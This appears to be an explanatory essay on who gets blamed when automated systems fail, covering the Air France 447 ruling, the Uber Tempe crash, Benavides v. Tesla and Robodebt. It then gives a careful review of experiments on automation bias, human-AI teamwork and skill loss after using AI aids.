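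On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash and fined each the maximum of €225,000. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the court's ruling that they were "solely and entirely responsible". In its summary of reasons, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) rejected the defence's claim that the pilots' mistakes had broken the chain of causation. It held that Air France's failure to train its crews had certainly, though indirectly, contributed to the deaths. According to the Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court, so the convictions may not stand.

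A person can help to cause a death without deserving blame for it, so the ruling need not contradict the BEA, which included "inappropriate control inputs" in its account of the accident. AFP reports that the court did not rule out errors by the pilots, but thought the companies had left them unprepared for an extremely complex failure. The presiding judge said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them". The two courts differed mainly about what would have happened if the companies had acted differently. If better training would certainly have helped to save the aircraft, the lack of it contributed to the crash. Nobody can repeat the flight with a better-trained crew, so each court had to judge how certain it could be.

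### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and the system and to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, established the sequence of events from the car's data and published its final report in November 2019.

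| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 seconds | Laser sensors detect her, and the software treats her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 seconds | The classification changes back and forth between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 seconds | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
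| 1.5 seconds | The classification returns to unknown object, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises that she is in the car's path, but holds back any emergency response for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | The car begins to slow down and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez takes hold of the wheel |
| Impact | The car hits Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour |

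Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software went wrong in a way that its designers could have foreseen. They had made no provision for pedestrians who cross a road away from a crossing. Each time the program reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving steadily into the car's path. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard, and they relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. They had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo's tests suggested that this system would have prevented the collision in most versions of the scenario.

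Vasquez, the operator, was streaming a television talent show on her phone. The safety board found that she had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, including from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. Vasquez told investigators that she had been looking at the screen for the self-driving system, and her lawyers later said she had only been listening to the show. The Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped about 13 metres short of Herzberg.

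The safety board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had led it to assess risks badly, supervise its operators poorly and do too little about their complacency. Uber had put two people in each car until late 2017, when it removed one. It recorded video of its operators but rarely watched it, and it had no safety division. The board also criticised Arizona for overseeing the tests poorly, and noted that Herzberg had been impaired by drugs when she crossed.

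In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person charged, for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish wrote before most of this had happened, and noticed how quickly attention moved to the operator. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that prosecutors might charge the driver. Elish questioned whether anyone should have been given such a job, since engineers already knew that people are bad at taking over suddenly. Uber's engineers had made the job harder with an alert that sounded too late to act on.

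### Benavides v. Tesla

Customers who use Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, supervise it themselves. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it, drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

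Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot was defective because it did too little to keep drivers attentive and let them use it on roads it was not designed for, and that Tesla had not warned drivers enough about its limits. McGee testified that he had trusted the car to brake if something was in front of it. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame, since he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and Tesla told drivers to stay attentive.

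On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, and 33% to Tesla. It valued the harm at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share roughly $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which are meant to punish a defendant and discourage others from similar conduct. Tesla owed about $243 million in total. The law firm WSHB, writing from the defence side, calls the verdict the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to the operation of Autopilot.

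The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The appeal was still pending after the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others filed briefs in July, according to the Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would require carmakers to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the punitive damages, arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury found the driver mainly responsible.

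The foundation's first point is weaker than it looks. A driver can be mainly responsible for a crash while the manufacturer's smaller part in it is still bad enough to deserve punishment. Similarly, a bar that knowingly serves a drunk driver may deserve a penalty, even though the driver deserves a heavier one. The appeal court has to decide whether Tesla's conduct was that bad under Florida law.

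### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its program did simple arithmetic and used no machine learning. Each person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. When those figures didn't match the income a recipient had reported, and the recipient couldn't explain why, the program divided the year's income by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

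Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman earns $1,300 a fortnight for half the year. She then loses her job and claims benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she has no income. Her annual income of $16,900 averages $650 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, the program calculates that she received $250 too much each fortnight and owes $3,250, when she actually owes nothing.

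For years, officials had compared benefit claims with tax records and used a mismatch mainly as a reason to investigate. An officer would look at the file and could ask the employer for pay records before deciding whether there was a debt. The department handled about 20,000 cases a year this way, whereas the automated scheme, at its height, opened about 20,000 a week. It saved labour by leaving the investigation to recipients, who had to find payslips that were sometimes several years old. The first letters did not give the telephone number of the team responsible.

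The government conceded in court in November 2019 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. In 2021 a Federal Court judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. She called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that the proposed use of averaging would need a change in the law, but officials went ahead without one. Tribunal members later repeatedly set aside debts based on averaging. An appeal might have produced a binding ruling, but the department neither appealed nor stopped averaging. The commission also heard from the families of young men who had killed themselves after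 receiving demands for money. Holmes blamed ministers and senior officials, and referred some people for possible prosecution or disciplinary action. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times.

Officers had sometimes averaged incomes before 2015, but automation made this faulty shortcut the normal method and removed the person most likely to notice that a particular debt made no sense. Putting officers back might not have helped if their managers had told them to approve the averaged figures. The lawyers and tribunal members were human checks too, and they found the fault, but their superiors ignored them.

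### Who took the blame

Elish argues that the operator tends to get the blame and doesn't deserve so much of it. The Tempe crash fits the first claim well. Uber chose the software, the delay, the number of people in the car and how closely to supervise them, yet prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat. The second claim fits less well, because Vasquez had a brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road, and if the police were right she could have stopped the car. Her case would be a clearer example if she had been watching the road for hours and her attention had lapsed for three seconds. Uber's escape from prosecution looks more unfair than the charge against her.

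The Tempe case also shows that more information doesn't always shift blame away from the operator. Elish expected moral crumple zones to form mainly right after an accident, before anyone has investigated it. But the grand jury indicted Vasquez about nine months after the safety board publicly described Uber's failings.

With Air France 447, blame moved in the opposite direction. Elish found that American news reports in 2012 concentrated on the pilots, although the BEA had also described faults in training and design. Fourteen years later, the appeal court put all the legal responsibility on the manufacturer and the airline. If the conviction stands, the pilots were a moral crumple zone in the press but not in the final judgment. However, all three pilots died in the crash, so only the companies could be tried. The court might have divided the blame differently if a pilot had survived to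 stand trial.

The Benavides jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver, McGee, and the rest to the manufacturer. McGee was searching the floor for his phone, so his share does not seem excessive and is poor evidence of a moral crumple zone. The verdict does suggest that a warning to stay attentive doesn't always protect a manufacturer. In 2015 Elon Musk said that drivers could not yet abdicate responsibility to the car. Elish took this to mean that the driver kept all of it, but the jury held the manufacturer partly responsible.

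Robodebt had no operator to blame for individual decisions. The welfare recipients were the people closest to the system, and at first they bore the consequences of its errors. Elish describes something similar with Google's early self-driving cars. Other drivers kept rear-ending them, and Google's reports attributed nearly all the collisions to human error, though the cars may have braked in ways people didn't expect. In both cases, the burden fell on people who had never agreed to supervise an automated system.

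The kind of proceeding may explain these outcomes as well as the kind of machine does. American prosecutors looked for a crime and found one person's negligence easier to prove than a company's. A Florida jury could split the fault, and a royal commission could trace the decisions up to Cabinet. This is only a plausible reading, because the cases are few and very different. It suggests that courts often address a narrower version of philosophers' questions about who is responsible, because they can judge only the people and companies brought before them.

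### What failures leave out

Inquiries start from failures, so a person who reads only inquiries will underestimate how often people succeed. To correct for this, the BEA took the unusual step of studying 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or similar A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every crew kept the aircraft within its safe limits. Most stayed close to their altitude, though some deliberately descended after a stall warning. The investigators also compared accounts from crews in 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13, so at least 28 other crews had faced a failure like the one on flight 447 and survived.

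The comparison also changes the explanation of the crash. None of the 13 crews appears to have applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four did not recognise the problem. Nine had stall warnings, and many of the crews who gave accounts had doubted such warnings. Because these crews landed safely, the same omissions by the crew of flight 447 can't by themselves explain why it crashed. Flight 447 differed from the other flights in its sustained climb into a stall.

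Even this comparison doesn't show how often crews fail. The BEA left out several other events because it had too little information about them, and some crews may never have reported theirs. In most kinds of work, nobody makes such a comparison. A test driver who brakes in time is recorded only in a log, and a royal commission had no reason to investigate cases in which an Australian benefits officer telephoned an employer and found that there was no debt. Accident reports therefore can't show whether automation has made an activity safer overall. Elish accepts that it has made flying much safer.

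Court cases cover an even narrower selection of accidents. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within days, so no civil jury divided the fault between the company and its operator. Tesla settled a lawsuit over the death of another Autopilot user, Walter Huang, just before the trial was due to start in 2024. Companies have the strongest reason to settle cases they expect to lose, but they may also settle ones they expect to win, to avoid publicity. Verdicts are therefore a poor guide to how often a manufacturer is at fault.

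Knowing how an event ended also distorts people's judgment of those involved. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events. Those who were told the outcome thought it had been more likely from the start than the others did, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. A reader of the Tempe timeline knows that the object on the radar is a woman with a bicycle. Someone listening to the recording from flight 447 knows that the stall warning is genuine, but the crew had heard it sound briefly and stop at the start of the emergency.

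Good investigators try to establish what the operator could see at the time. The BEA's team worked out which messages were on the pilots' screens and where the flight director's lines were from moment to moment. But the recorder had stored the speed shown on the left-hand display, not the right-hand one in front of the pilot flying. For part of the 41 seconds after the probes froze, the investigators could not establish what speed his display showed.

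## Experiments on when people follow a machine's advice

Since the 1990s, psychologists have run experiments in which they give an automated aid to some people and not to others, and decide in advance when the aid will be wrong. This lets them compare how people act with and without the aid, which an accident inquiry can't do because it can't rerun the flight without the autopilot. The first experiments used simulated cockpits, and recent ones have used chatbots.

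### Errors of omission and commission

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. Each of 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. For half the students, the computer announced these events and which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the computer could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

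The computer failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who missed one of these problems because the machine hadn't reported it made an error of omission. On six other events, the computer gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students who obeyed made an error of commission, meaning that they followed the machine against better evidence or without checking.

Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Those with the computer also obeyed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter obeyed all six. The other students had no instructions to obey, so there is no matching figure for them.

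Skitka and colleagues wrote in their abstract that people without the aid outperformed those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. In the NASA report, however, people without the aid did better only on the events that the computer got wrong. Over all 100 events, the students with the computer gave 88.7 correct responses and the others gave 83.7. Those with the computer gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. Overall, they were almost exactly as accurate as the computer.

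The students underrated the computer, guessing that it had announced about 81% of events when it had announced 94%, so overrating it does not explain their over-reliance. Those who agreed most strongly that it relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka also tried to find out whether people obey a wrong instruction because they don't look at the gauges or because they look and disbelieve them. In a written exercise, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Skitka told them how reliable each source was, and they mostly went with the more reliable one, showing no preference for the computer on average. This suggests that the students in the simulator obeyed wrong instructions because they hadn't checked the gauges, although people answering a questionnaire have no joystick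 to attend to and may reason better.

### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects professionals from over-relying on a machine's advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each image, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers were only simulating one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

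| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. But the gap between the columns includes any benefit from the right suggestions as well as any harm from the wrong ones, and the experiment can't separate the two. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with reading without AI. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% of the images correctly alone, for example, the right suggestions raised her score by 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 40.

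A smaller study that Sánchez reviews does include the unaided comparison. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast-screening service in Britain interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. The typical reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when working alone, but 39% when using the AI. These additional misses are errors of omission, like the students'. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking showed the readers looked less often and more briefly at cancers the AI hadn't marked. Because the study had only ten readers and used images chosen to contain many AI errors, it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

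### Advice from chatbots

A chatbot can give advice on almost anything, and its users often can't tell which questions it answers well. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group worked with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. When the tasks suited the model, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more of them, worked about 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it. On a task that the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer.

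The study is old for its field. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) notes that it appeared in a journal only in March 2026, two and a half years after the working paper, and by then developers had replaced GPT-4 several times. A current model might well solve the problem that GPT-4 got wrong. The 19-point loss is therefore weak evidence of what AI can't do now, but it still shows that skilled people can do worse when they use a system that is good at most of their work.

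Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, controlled the chatbot's errors more closely. They used seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. For example, if a pen and a notebook cost $5.50 together and the notebook costs $5 more than the pen, the pen seems to cost 50 cents but actually costs 25. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to about half the puzzles and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

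People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not, and they were more confident in their answers than people without it (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale). Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps evaluating the result.

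The figure of 80% overstates how gullible people were, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and those working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already settled on 50 cents before seeing the chatbot give the same answer was not deferring to it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the harm. That drop was smaller than the gain from correct answers, so people with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time still averaged around 51%, slightly more than people without one. Trusting a well-known chatbot on short puzzles was not foolish either, since nobody had warned them that it would be wrong so often.

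In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 47% to 33% among people without the chatbot. Among regular users of the chatbot, accuracy fell from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. Regular users with a correct chatbot therefore did better under the time limit than people without a chatbot did with more time.

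### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore machines that are right. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people chose whether to stake their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake. The researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

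Later evidence doesn't support the claim that people generally dislike algorithms. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that ordinary people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Experts in the subject gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received incorrect advice that the researchers attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so some of what researchers call automation bias may just be the way people take advice from any source.

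Dietvorst's and Logg's experiments differ in what participants knew about the machine's performance. Dietvorst's participants were most averse to the model after seeing it fail, whereas people who have seen no failures have little reason to avoid using one. But seeing failures doesn't always make people less willing to follow advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right, so they could discover that the chatbot was often wrong. When they consulted it, they followed its correct answers slightly more often than those who got no feedback (92% against 88%).

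A trial with doctors may show under-reliance. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases to diagnose. Half the doctors could use GPT-4, and the other half had only their usual reference sources. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so doctors would apparently have done much better by adopting all its conclusions. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or may have asked the model poor questions and so never seen the good advice. The trial did not test either explanation.

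### When a person improves on the aid

A person who works with an aid can correct its errors, but she can also overrule it when it is right. In an invented example, an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person working alone is right in 80. When she uses the aid, she corrects 4 of its 10 errors but rejects 9 of its 90 right answers. Together they are right in 90 − 9 + 4 = 85 cases, which is better than the person alone but worse than the aid alone.

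In general, if the aid is right with probability *a*, and she corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly rejects a share *w* of its right answers, her accuracy is *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. She is more accurate than the aid alone only if *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). With an aid that is right 90% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. In the example she is only four times as likely (40% against 10%). If the aid were right 99% of the time, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

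Telling her to be more sceptical would lower her score unless she also got better at telling the aid's errors from its right answers. If she overruled the aid twice as often in both cases, she would correct 8 errors but reject 18 right answers, and score 80, no better than working alone. But accuracy isn't always the right goal. If the 4 errors she corrects are missed cancers and the 9 she introduces are unnecessary repeat scans, a hospital may reasonably prefer her 85 to the aid's 90.

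Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations so that they could combine results from very different tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

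This average hides a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same procedure for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
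| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The likely explanation, a hypothesis from Vaccaro and colleagues, is that people who know a subject well can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who were barely better than chance at detecting fake reviews had no good basis for overruling the AI.

The kind of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks in which people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 on tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image. With only 34 results for creative tasks, that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too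 uncertain to be strong evidence.

Comparing a person and an AI working together with the better of the two working alone is also a demanding test. To use only the better one, an employer has to know beforehand which it is, and the law or good sense may rule out using the AI alone. In such cases, the improvement over unaided people is the more relevant result. The pooled experiments ended in mid-2023, before most of today's language models existed. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and in these experiments people's involvement lowered the score on tasks where the AI was better.

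Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the overall result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reanalysed the same 74 papers. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions, the person and the AI together did better than the better of the two alone by 0.12, while in the other conditions they did worse by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak. None of the experiments gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may also have differed in other ways.

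### Remedies

Most remedies researchers have tried aim to help people tell good advice from bad, or at least make them stop and think. The simplest is a warning. In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction from the flight computer and told some students that they must check each one. Neither measure reduced the number of wrong instructions they obeyed, and neither did adding a second crew member to share the monitoring. Students who had learned about errors of omission and commission, and how to prevent them, obeyed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many events that the computer did not announce. Students who remember the training can check an instruction when it appears, but nothing prompts them to look for a problem when the computer gives no instruction.

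Doctors trained in AI can also be misled by its errors. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

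In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. Explanations might be expected to help because a doctor who can see why the software flagged a possible cancer might notice a bad reason. A confidence display might show her when to look harder, and Dratsch recommended showing the probability of each output, according to *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, from the Radiological Society of North America. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers shift their attention to other things, such as how to divide the work.

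Berger and colleagues think it is too early to give up on explanations. When people received explanations but never learned the correct answers, people and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people received both explanations and correct answers, the combination did better by 0.30, though this figure comes from only 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. The difference may arise because an explanation can sound equally good whether the answer is right or wrong, so people need to see the outcomes before they can tell which explanations to believe. An experiment that varies both the explanations and whether people learn the correct answers would have to confirm this.

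In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers when they consulted it, compared with 20% in the control group. Their accuracy on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong was 46%, against 31% in the control group. However, feedback and money also raised accuracy on a puzzle that people did without the chatbot, from 42% to 64%. When the chatbot was wrong, people therefore scored about 12 points below their unaided level in the control group and about 19 points below it in the group with incentives. The incentives made people think harder in general, but they don't appear to have reduced the harm from bad advice. This comparison is rough because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot. The experiment also can't separate the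 effect of the money from that of the feedback.

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can use a system's advice, by requiring them to answer first, wait, or ask for the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared three such designs with ordinary AI explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but they mainly benefited people who already enjoyed effortful thinking, and who may have needed the help least. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so staff might resent such a design if an employer introduced it.

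Answering first may also make people defend their answer against good advice, much as Goh and colleagues suspect the doctors in their trial did. In the invented example, cognitive forcing helps only if it raises the share of errors the person corrects without too large a rise in the share of right answers she rejects. An experiment that reports only a fall in over-reliance does not show whether people also rejected more good advice. Mitchell and colleagues propose that users record their own judgment before seeing an AI agent's, but the proposal needs a test that counts both the errors corrected and the right answers rejected.

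### From the laboratory to work

The aids in these experiments fail far more often than a useful product would. Dratsch's simulated AI was wrong on 30% of the test images, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong on about half of the puzzles. Radiologists in a hospital would see fewer wrong suggestions, but they might follow a larger share of those, which would fit Endsley's work on reliable automation.

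Experiments also differ from real work in their stakes and participants. A student who misses a gauge loses nothing, and a radiologist in a reading experiment knows that no patient will be harmed. Greater responsibility may make professionals more careful, but it doesn't remove the problem. Skitka mentions a companion study in which two-person crews of pilots also made these errors in a NASA simulator. But professionals at work may know their tools better than a volunteer can after an hour, and some find out how their cases turned out. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether the computer was right, though a radiologist who clears a scan may not hear about a missed tumour for years.

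Trials with real patients avoid several of these problems because the software makes errors at its normal rate. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and had 44% less reading work. Cancers found between screening rounds, which can indicate missed cases, were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000). In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found precancerous growths in 55% of patients when software marked possible growths during the examination, and in 40% without it. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients died of cancer.

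These results are compatible with the reading experiments. MASAI compared two complete ways of organising the work, so the benefit from many correct prompts could outweigh some harm from the wrong ones, as it did for Skitka's students. The trial's results don't show how often the AI's failure to mark a cancer led a reader to overlook one they would have found alone.

Sánchez suggests why doctors gained from AI in these trials but not in Goh's. When software marks a spot on an image, the doctor can check it at a glance, but checking a diagnosis proposed by a chatbot takes much the same reasoning as working out the diagnosis herself. No trial has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, people should be better able to correct an aid that points to evidence than an equally accurate one that only gives an answer.

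## Experiments on what people can do after the aid is removed

A doctor who diagnoses better with a chatbot may do better, worse or just as well as before when the chatbot is down. To study this, researchers randomly assign people to practise a task with or without an aid, then give both groups the same test without it.

The group that had the aid may do worse for several reasons. Suppose both groups would have scored 60 before practising, and the aided group now scores 65 and the other group 75. The aided group has lost no skill, but it has missed most of the improvement the other group got from practice, which is never-skilling on a small scale. If it had scored 55, it would have lost skill as well. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they also test people beforehand, on questions of the same difficulty. People may also score badly because they have stopped trying. Researchers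 can look for this by recording how often people give up, or discourage it by paying for correct answers.

### Fractions and reading after practice with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems that became steadily harder. Just over half had GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After the 12 problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

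| Experiment | People analysed | Correct on the test, after AI / without AI | Skipped on the test, after AI / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment has the largest gap and is the least trustworthy. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, to leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions. But people with AI could reach that score by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI (26%) and only 6 of the 191 with it (3%). The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions, and would have scored lower on the test even if the AI had done no harm. This could account for the whole gap. If everyone excluded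 would have got all three test problems wrong, the average over all 354 people would be about 55% in both groups. That assumption is extreme, but the experiment needed repeating.

In the second experiment, 667 people first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped those who solved none. Neither group had AI yet, so the check was equally hard for both, and they lost similar shares of people (12% with AI and 13% without). Liu and colleagues gave the group without AI a sidebar showing worked solutions to the three easy problems, then removed it before the test so that both groups experienced a sudden change. The gap in test scores shrank from 17 points to 6. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about one experiment in 50 (p = 0.019).

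The difference in skipping was not statistically significant this time (p = 0.24). Most of the skips came from a few people who skipped two or all three of the problems, which makes an average difference of 3 points hard to distinguish from chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that the average also hides differences in how people had used the AI. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers skipped 13% of the test problems, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints or clarification.

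Test scores followed the same pattern. The 61% of AI users who had mainly asked for answers got 65% of the test problems right, and the 27% who had asked for hints got 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more diligent to begin with, and we can't conclude from their scores that hints are harmless. The remaining 12% said they had not used the AI. They had practised unaided, like the group without AI, yet they scored 89%, 12 points higher than that group. The AI can hardly have caused this difference, so the people who chose to do without it probably differed from the rest. All these groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems, but performance on easy problems is a poor guide to who will persist with hard ones. To find out whether hints protect people, researchers would have to randomly assign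 some participants to an AI that gives only hints.

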